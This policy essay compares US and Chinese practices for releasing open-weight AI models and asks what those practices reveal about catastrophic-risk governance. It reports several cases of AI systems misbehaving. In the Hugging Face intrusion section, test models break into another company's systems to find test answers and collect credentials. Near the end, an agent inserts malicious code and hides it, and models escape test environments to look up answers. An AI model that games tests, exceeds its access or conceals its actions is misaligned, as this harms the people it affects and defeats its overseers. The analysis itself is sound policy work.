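Publishing also helps with recruitment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that open source was more cultural than commercial and that contributing to it earned respect. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University paper, likewise describes open release as a way for Chinese researchers to gain credibility abroad. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says a popular open model helps start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax attract staff, investors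 and customers.

Analysts disagree most about whether a shortage of computing power explains open release. A company that cannot serve everyone who wants its model can publish the weights and let other firms run it. Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the US, Cheung and Wang report, and Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3. But Kotasthane and colleagues consider scarcity a secondary factor at most. They cite spare capacity at Chinese cloud providers, and note that Alibaba, which has more computing power than any other Chinese company, has also published the most open-weight models.

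However, spare capacity may not help a start-up that can't afford to rent it, so scarcity is a plausible motive for Moonshot. It is a poor explanation of the releases by Alibaba, which has since gone back to withholding its best model.

The Chinese state encourages open release too. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have put millions into open-source AI, according to Luong. But Meinhardt and colleagues found that the state had mostly supported open-weight developers by creating favourable conditions rather than by subsidising them directly, and that DeepSeek rose with little or no state help. ByteDance operates under the same government and keeps the models behind Doubao closed, so companies evidently still have a choice.

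### Reasons to withhold

Developers also have business reasons to keep weights private. A developer that does so can charge for every use of its model, while one that publishes the weights must compete with other companies selling the same model. US companies also have more spending to recover. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. Much of the US companies' advantage comes from their training methods and data, and keeping the weights private helps protect these trade secrets.

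Revenue also affects release decisions in China. Cheung and Wang report that in January 2026, Chinese media described a dispute at Alibaba between technical staff who wanted to publish weights in full and managers who gave higher priority to API income. Webster thinks business reasons best explain why Alibaba kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed in 2026.

Li, Yang and Liang don't mention catastrophic risk in their remarks, which could suggest a lack of concern. But the remarks date from 2024 and 2025, when open models were much less capable of hacking, and commercial motives can explain closed release just as fully. Luong does not settle whether China prefers openness or adopted it out of necessity. Either way, a company could make the same choice whether or not it worries about catastrophe.

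Meinhardt and colleagues see some evidence that Chinese developers focus less on safety than US ones, but it comes from tests of DeepSeek's safeguards, not from its decision to publish model weights. They also describe CAISI's twelvefold difference as a jailbreaking result, but CAISI measured it for agent hijacking.

### Whom withholding delays

Even a developer that thinks only about risk has to work out whom it would delay by withholding a model. A state intelligence agency may be able to steal the weights or obtain a similar model elsewhere, while a hospital's security team goes without. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model of this problem to compare the benefits and harms of different release policies over time.

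The analysis considers three groups. If a developer withholds its model, sophisticated attackers (such as state agencies and organised criminals) and defenders (such as security teams and open-source software maintainers) can look for a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

Each group that looks for a substitute finds one at a rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The probability that it has found one by time *t* is 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*). If *q* measures how useful the AI model is to the group, immediate publication raises the group's expected capability at time *t* by *q* × *e*^(−λ*t*). A group gains more from publication if it would otherwise have waited longer.

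Commey's main condition is that λ is higher for sophisticated attackers than for defenders. Withholding then gives those attackers an advantage, because they get around the restriction sooner. The table shows the position after one year, with *q* set to 1 for everyone and using Commey's rates, which are illustrative, not measured.

| Who finds substitutes faster? | Group | λ | Chance of having a substitute if the model is withheld | Capability added by publishing |
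|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Attackers | Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Defenders | Sophisticated attackers | 0.20 | 18% | 0.82 |
| Defenders | Defenders | 1.50 | 78% | 0.22 |

When attackers find substitutes for the model faster than defenders do, withholding it delays defenders more. When defenders are faster, withholding it mainly delays attackers, and publishing it would add almost four times as much to attackers' capability as to defenders'. The result also depends on how useful the model is to each side. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to attackers, publishing it still adds slightly more to attackers' capability (0.68 against 0.61).

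Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes for a published model, so publishing it gives them nearly its full capability. Commey therefore does not treat the main condition as sufficient grounds for release. The full calculation also includes casual misuse, the benefits of wider access and the losses from being unable to recall the weights.

Commey ran it for 2,048 combinations of inputs and recorded which of four policies did best:

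- Open weights with safeguards won in 43.6% of cases.
- Early access for selected defenders, followed by publication, won in 31.3%.
- Controlled access, with no publication, won in 18.3%.
- Open weights with minimal restrictions won in 6.8%.

These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With wider ranges, controlled access ranked first in 32.3% of cases. The result also depended heavily on the level of casual misuse. Controlled access ranked first in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest.

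Casual misuse matters especially for biological weapons, where one amateur with a capable model might do enormous harm. Defenders also probably gain less in biology. A model that finds software flaws can help fix them within days, but one that helps design a pathogen does not produce and distribute a vaccine. The case for publishing is therefore stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, although Commey treats the harm from a catastrophe in either field as an input rather than estimating it.

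Nobody has measured how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes, so two equally worried developers could reach opposite conclusions about releasing weights. 刘 reports that DeepSeek argued, in a policy since withdrawn, that open weights strengthen society's defences. That belief suits a company that gains users by publishing, just as a belief in restriction suits a company that sells access. Either belief can still be sincere, and may be correct.

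The marginal risk of releasing a model also differs between developers. The leading US companies more often have a model that nobody else can match, while Chinese developers more often have one that resembles what people can already download. The two groups could therefore make different release choices even if they were equally concerned about catastrophic risk.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 makes it harder to infer a developer's view of catastrophic risk from its release choices, because a closed developer's models carried out the attack and an open-weight model helped with the defence. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when the models broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. Commey reports that OpenAI's investigation in August identified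 an internal research model, IM1, as the main driver of the attack.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing system. The AI agents then collected login credentials and moved through several internal server clusters over a weekend. They left a log of more than 17,000 events.

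Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that hosted models, including Claude Opus and Fable, refused to do much of the investigation. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and analysed the log in hours instead of the usual days, which also kept the credentials in the log inside its own systems.

Wei (2026) used the incident to argue, in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, that closed models are not inherently safer. Brookings concluded that open-weight models are not inherently less secure, and Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defenders.

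This single incident is enough to show that a model can cause harm while its developer still holds the weights, and that safeguards meant to stop attackers can obstruct defenders at a critical moment. It also shows that an open-weight model was good enough for this particular job.

The Hugging Face case cannot show how often such cases occur. Nobody gave the same log to a range of open and closed models under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much the result depended on GLM-5.2 itself. A US open-weight model might have worked as well, since Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run privately and that would not refuse. GLM-5.2's compliance also has a drawback, since it built exploits just as readily in CAISI's tests.

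Hugging Face's solution also did not strictly require public weights. Commey suggests that critical organisations could keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own servers, or that providers could offer an emergency mode to identified responders. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The incident is even weaker evidence of attitudes to risk. OpenAI failed to contain a test, which is separate from its decision to keep the weights private. Z.ai had not published GLM-5.2 with this emergency in mind. Most of what is known also comes from the two companies involved, and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account of the attack, according to Fortune (2026).

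### Choices that cost the developer something

A release choice is better evidence that a developer is concerned about catastrophic risk when a company indifferent to that risk would be unlikely to make the same choice. Keeping a flagship model closed while selling access to it is weak evidence, because this is often the most profitable option. Withholding a finished model from paying customers is at least somewhat stronger evidence, as is removing an ability that customers would pay for or delaying publication when the delay loses users to competitors.

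Developers in both countries have made such choices, though most have another possible explanation.

| Developer | Choice | What it gave up | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 | Wider sales of a finished model | Publicity |
| Anthropic | Moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027 | About two months of development time | Technical preparation |
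| OpenAI | Postponed the release of gpt-oss in summer 2025 | Earlier adoption | Time to improve the model |
| OpenAI | Paused training of internal models to meet safety standards, as it disclosed in November 2026 | Development time | Fixing faults that would also have put off customers |
| Tencent | Left offensive hacking material out of Hy4's training | Usefulness to security professionals | Complying with expected export rules |
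| Moonshot | Limited the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Usefulness to security professionals | Complying with expected export rules |
| Z.ai | Held back GLM-5.3's weights for about 11 days for security evaluation | Earlier adoption | More time to sell hosted access |
| Z.ai | Launched GLM-5.4 without a date for publishing its weights | Earlier adoption | More time to sell hosted access |

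Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the strongest example of a developer acting on concern about risk. The company turned away customers who would have paid for the model, although announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell can also be good publicity. It later developed a less capable version for the public, according to Webster. 刘 also reports interruptions to training, which rivals could use to catch up. Neither case involved a decision about open weights, so they are evidence of concern about risk but not of how that concern affects whether developers release weights.

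Tencent and Moonshot may have adopted their limits because of the ban on malicious-code technology in China's draft export catalogue. But Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro only a week after the draft took effect as a registration requirement, which was probably too soon to retrain a model in response, unless the company knew what was coming. Tencent had a few more weeks, but it had probably also done most of Hy4's training by then. The limits are so reasonable evidence of concern about cyberattacks, although neither company has shown how much business it gave up.

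A delay in publishing weights is weaker evidence of how a developer regards catastrophic risk if the developer sells hosted access in the meantime. Kotasthane and colleagues point out that such a delay lets a company earn money before anyone else can run the model. Z.ai planned to use its delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights for security evaluation, but the delay was no longer than usual for a Chinese flagship model in 2026.

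The benefit to defenders was probably small. In Commey's model, early access helps only if defenders put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. At the baseline rates, an 11-day window gives a representative defender about a 7% chance of doing so, even if nobody else can use the model during that time. A year would give about a 70% chance.

Withholding Mythos Preview probably cost more than any of the Chinese examples did. This may be because Chinese developers have had fewer occasions for such a choice, since the models they released were usually weaker than those already available from US companies. GLM-5.3 is a partial exception because attackers could not already download a model as good at hacking. Z.ai still published its weights within two weeks.

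## Whether release norms show how well a country governs catastrophic risk

Some analysts go beyond single companies and judge whole countries by what their developers release. A release norm is what developers in a country usually do when they decide whether and how to publish weights. An indicator is an observable practice that people use as evidence of something harder to observe, in this case the quality of a country's catastrophic-risk governance. The claim that China's release norm is a good indicator rests on a short argument:

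1. Chinese developers publish weights close to the best in the world, with few published safety tests.
2. A country that governed catastrophic risk well would prevent that.
3. So China governs catastrophic risk worse than the United States does.

The conclusion compares two countries, but the premises are about only one. The argument also requires a premise that the United States prevents such releases, or at least governs the risk better in some other way.

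### The case for the argument

In *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) argues that Chinese AI governance is an instrument of political control and is not about safety "in the Western sense". He describes open-weight release as one of the main routes by which the dangers of Chinese AI reach the United States. He also wants officials to judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones, because a model that can run a cyber campaign is dangerous even if a better one exists.

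Other evidence suggests that nobody in China has clear responsibility for testing models before release. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance with rules, while the authorities concentrate on information security and content. A lab that does only what regulators require will not test whether its model can help users work with pathogens unless regulators require it. China has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not itself test frontier models.

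China's government has shown that it can hold back its AI industry. In 2023, it kept companies from launching chatbots for about six months while officials wrote standards, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about host Nathan Labenz's two weeks there in July 2026. Labenz adds that companies now deal with the Cyberspace Administration weekly, and sometimes daily. With that much contact and power, the government could presumably have delayed GLM-5.3, so it seems to have either chosen to allow the release or overlooked it.

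The possible harm is also grave. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The anecdote does not show whether the answer would have worked, but no developer could have blocked the request.

### Objections and replies

The argument assumes, among other things, that the released weights are close to the best models, and this holds for the most open Chinese developers. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 took first place from Claude Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard within a day of K3's launch. That leaderboard covers front-end work, the visible part of websites and apps, and K3 was well behind the best closed models at building exploits. But a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities still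 seems short when nobody can recall the weights.

Chinese models may undergo more safety testing than published results show. According to ChinAI, the government institute CAICT, whose published results are mostly anonymous, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that DeepSeek documented no safety testing before it released V3.2's weights, and that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy. DeepSeek later published one, in December 2026, but took it down a day later.

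Most of the disagreement is over whether a well-governed country would prevent such releases. If Webster is right that Beijing found the danger of K3 and similar models acceptable, China could have allowed the release as a deliberate decision about that risk. That would require officials to know what the models can do. One ChinaTalk contributor expects developers to tell regulators informally about a very dangerous capability before release. Another points out that everyone with the expertise to brief the leadership also has a stake in the AI race.

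Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once comparable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep them from malicious users elsewhere. This repeats the marginal-risk defence, which does not cover a developer that is first to make a capability freely available, as Z.ai was in cyber capabilities with GLM-5.3. AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* accepts that closing weights does not stop bad actors but argues that it delays them, which has some value against catastrophic risks.

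Labenz heard a different defence in China, which was that the largest open models have trillions of parameters, so a person in a mental health crisis will not be running one on a laptop, and regulators can concentrate on the businesses that offer the models as services. This is a sensible way to protect vulnerable users, but it works less well against a criminal group, which can rent the hardware to run a model itself.

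Özcan and colleagues reject the premise in another way. They want release to depend on demonstrated safety, so in their view a well-governed country would allow a near-frontier release backed by convincing evidence and stop one that lacked it.

That premise is more defensible, but it changes the argument by treating missing evidence, rather than the publication of weights, as the sign of weak governance. The American government does not require that evidence either. OpenAI ran its worst-case test on gpt-oss voluntarily, and no federal rule made Google or Meta publish comparable scores. China still has more near-frontier releases that would need such evidence, but much of that difference comes from the business decisions of American companies.

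### How much a practice reveals

A practice is informative if it is much more common under strong governance than under weak governance, or much less common. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(practice given strong governance) ÷ P(practice given weak governance)

The prior odds are the odds, before looking at the practice, that a country governs catastrophic risk well, and the posterior odds are the odds after looking at it. *P* stands for probability. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1, a 50% chance of strong governance. All the probabilities in the table are invented, and its last two rows apply only where developers publish flagship weights.

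| What developers usually do | Probability if governance is strong | Probability if governance is weak | Odds multiplied by | New chance of strong governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish flagship weights | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 44% |
| Withhold flagship weights | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Publish worst-case test results before the weights | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% |
| Publish weights without such results | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 31% |

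Releasing a flagship model's weights hardly changes the odds that a country governs catastrophic risk well, because companies have commercial reasons to release or withhold weights whether governance is good or poor. Publishing worst-case test results before release raises those odds sixfold. The tests are expensive and their results can embarrass the company, so developers would seldom publish them early unless someone expected them to.

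The argument's first premise combines two observations, that Chinese developers publish their flagship models and that they publish few tests. With the invented figures, the two together multiply the odds of strong governance by 0.8 × 0.44, or about 0.35, which lowers its probability from 50% to 26%. Publication of the models alone would have lowered it only to 44%, so most of the drop comes from how few tests the developers publish.

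Someone who accepts the original second premise would expect a well-governed country to prevent almost all flagship releases, and might set the probability of publication under strong governance at 0.05 instead of 0.4. Publication would then lower the odds of strong governance tenfold, and the chance of strong governance would drop to 9%. The dispute about what a well-governed country would do is therefore about this probability, which nobody has measured. Too few countries have frontier developers for anyone to estimate it from cases.

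Counting companies separately can also make weak evidence look strong. If five Chinese developers each publish the weights of a flagship model, and an analyst multiplies the odds of strong governance by 0.8 for each one, the probability falls from 50% to 25%. But the five releases are closer to one observation than to five, because the companies sell to many of the same customers and copy what works, as Z.ai did after seeing DeepSeek's success with R1.

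### When Meta led open releases

The argument can be tested against 2024, when a US company, Meta, led open releases with Llama 3.1. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many Chinese labs had at first built their models on Llama, while the head of Baidu was among China's strongest advocates of closed models. If publishing near-frontier weights shows weak governance, the United States should have ranked below China on this indicator at that time.

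The ranking would then have changed for reasons that have little to do with governance. Baidu opened ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025 because of competition from successful open models, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. The American position would have improved when Meta closed its flagship in April 2026, although Congress had passed no law on releasing weights. It would worsen again if Meta goes ahead with its August plan to publish Muse Spark 1.2. China's position would have improved slightly in November, when Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max.

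A supporter of the argument can fairly reply that Meta's models in 2024 were much less dangerous. Attackers could not use Llama 3.1 to do what GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's attack scenarios, and a government can reasonably permit a release in 2024 that it would stop in 2026. A critic could therefore consistently accept Meta's release and object to Z.ai's.

But the reply depends on how dangerous the particular model is, and a country's release norm does not measure that. An analyst would have to know what GLM-5.3 can do after hostile fine-tuning, what attackers could already download, and whether anyone in authority had checked. The same questions would apply to an equally capable American model. There are also few cases to judge by so far, because open-weight models have only recently become this good at hacking.

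### From companies to a country

Differences within a country can be larger than the difference between countries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, a panel of seven experts gave the US companies Anthropic and xAI 2.66 and 0.65. The Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.47. One company each in the United States, China and Europe received a failing grade, from which the institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one".

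Labenz thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI raise the American average almost by themselves, and that most of the reported difference in safety would disappear without them. Anthropic sponsors his podcast, so his claim is worth checking against the institute's scores. For this check, Google DeepMind counts as American because its parent company is.

| Companies included | US average | Chinese average | Gap |
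|---|---|---|---|
| All five US and three Chinese companies | 1.78 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Without Anthropic and OpenAI | 1.33 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Without Google DeepMind as well | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

These scores only partly support Labenz's claim. More than half of the gap remains without Anthropic and OpenAI, and most of the rest closes only when Google DeepMind is removed as well. His claim was also about safeguards, while the index covers much else, and removing the best companies from only one side makes the comparison lopsided. Anthropic and xAI are 2.01 points apart, about twice the gap between the national averages, so knowing that a company is American is fairly little help in predicting its grade.

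The three Chinese scores are closer together, but the index leaves out Moonshot, Tencent and ByteDance. The openness of these companies is not a clear guide to their safety work. Moonshot publishes the weights of its flagship models and has limited the hacking ability of the newest one. ByteDance keeps its best models closed and, according to an October headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, has a new safety department.

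A country governs partly through what it requires of companies, and neither country's rules decide whether a developer publishes the weights of its flagship model. The more cautious American practices are largely voluntary, so companies can abandon them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached red lines. It also attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to their regulatory environment rather than to their own leadership. If that is correct, national rules raise the Chinese companies' ratings and explain more about those ratings than about the American ones.

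The same practice can also mean different things in the two countries. Several Chinese companies signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit but did not publish the frameworks they had promised. Labenz calls this a real failure. His best guess is that companies and officials in China both regard standard-setting as the government's job and would see a company that published its own standards as overstepping. If he is right, a missing company policy would be weaker evidence of poor governance in China than in the United States, provided that the government sets adequate standards itself. The Chinese government has begun to do so with its AI Safety Governance Framework, though the framework is still only guidance. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that version 2.0 dealt much more fully with open-source models and catastrophic risks than the original did.

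Release norms also leave out dangers that arise while the developer holds the weights. A company can use a dangerous model internally for months before outsiders hear of it. The institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company. Theft of the weights would undo a cautious release decision. Closed models can also take harmful actions. MacCarthy cites a UK AI Security Institute report that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source repository and then hide what it had done.

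AI Proem compares escapes from testing environments at four labs and finds that the three closed models did the real damage, while the open one, Kimi K3, looked up test answers on GitHub. Each escape came from a badly configured test environment and had nothing to do with whether the weights were public. A country could therefore keep the weights of every flagship model private and still govern this kind of risk badly. Four labs are too few to show that closed models are more prone to such escapes, and the closed models were also more capable.

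Remler's own scheme illustrates how much of the risk from AI does not depend on releasing weights. Alongside the spread of Chinese models, he lists the Chinese state's direct use of AI for purposes such as cyber operations and surveillance. Withholding weights would not reduce that danger, and might reserve the best models for the state. Another American worry is that Chinese models will send users' data to China. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology, argues in Semafor that this depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. That is reassuring about data, but it doesn't change what an attacker can do with a private copy of a model.

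### Weights cross borders

Weights published in one country can be used in any other, so a country's exposure to misuse depends partly on other countries' release norms. Suppose, with invented scores, that the best open model from country A scores 80 on a test of hacking ability and the best from country B scores 50. Attackers in both countries can use A's model, so they lose nothing if B's developers stop offering weights. If A's developers stop instead, the best model available for new downloads scores 50, although earlier copies of A's model remain in circulation.

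A country can therefore be better at governing its own risk than at limiting the risk its companies create for others, and Labenz thinks this may be true of China. Chinese officials believe they could largely reverse a release at home by pressuring cloud providers and removing the model from domestic platforms. Labenz finds it plausible that they could even detect an unregistered data centre by its electricity use. No other government has that capacity, so a release that China could partly reverse at home would be permanent elsewhere. Beijing could judge a release acceptable without accounting for the danger it poses to other countries.

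This is the best remaining reason to draw conclusions from China's release norm, but it is limited evidence because it depends on Labenz's reading of private conversations with unnamed people. The confidence he describes would also be misplaced for biological weapons, since a pathogen released abroad could reach China, and for cyberattacks, since a hacker abroad could attack Chinese companies.

American norms have also affected China, as Llama's role in early Chinese models shows. American policy may also affect how much testing Chinese labs do. Several people told Asia Society that US restrictions on computing power leave the labs with fewer resources for safety evaluations. Chinese labs have an interest in making this claim because they would gain from looser restrictions. If the claim is even partly true, the number of tests they publish reflects US export policy as well as Chinese governance.

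MacCarthy compares the cooperation he wants between the two governments with their existing joint work against child abuse networks and scam centres. A shared test before publication would reduce risk in both countries without requiring either to adopt the other's release norm.

### Which practices reveal most

Some observable practices reveal much more about how well a country governs catastrophic risk than whether its developers release the weights of their flagship models. The ranking below, from most to least revealing, is based on judgement because nobody has measured how common each practice is under strong and weak governance.

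| Rank | Practice | Why it reveals much or little |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A government delays or stops a release because of tests for catastrophic risk | It shows directly that officials can detect a danger and will accept a cost to prevent it. China's delays in 2023 do not qualify, because they came while officials were still writing general standards for chatbots. |
| 2 | Outsiders check a worst-case fine-tuning test, and the results come out before the weights | The test measures what an attacker could do, and a bad result can still change the decision. OpenAI came closest with gpt-oss, but made the final judgement itself. |
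| 3 | A developer withholds or weakens a finished model after a bad result | The developer gives up revenue or users. Outsiders often cannot tell whether safety was the real reason. |
| 4 | A developer publishes scores for dangerous capabilities with each launch | Others can check the scores against their own tests, but the developer chooses what to measure. |
| 5 | A developer adopts a written release gate | The gate reveals little until it blocks or changes a release. DeepSeek withdrew its policy before anyone could see it applied. |
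| 6 | A company or government makes a general safety pledge | Pledges cost little to make or abandon. Future of Life Institute considers stated commitments an unreliable guide to actual practice. |
| 7 | Developers publish or withhold their flagships | Commercial motives explain both choices. |
| 8 | Developers publish many models | The count treats a small speech model like a flagship. |

A practice's place in the ranking can change when a law requires it. If only one developer publishes its capability scores, that is evidence about the developer. Publication becomes weaker evidence about any one company's attitude and stronger evidence about the country's governance when every developer has to publish and a regulator checks the scores. The computing threshold in California's law matters for the same reason, because the company still decides whether to disclose if the law doesn't cover a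 model like gpt-oss.

No single practice covers every catastrophic risk. Concordia AI said in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A worst-case test in biology could be excellent evidence of how a developer handles weapons risk, but it would not show whether the same developer can keep an agent inside a test environment.
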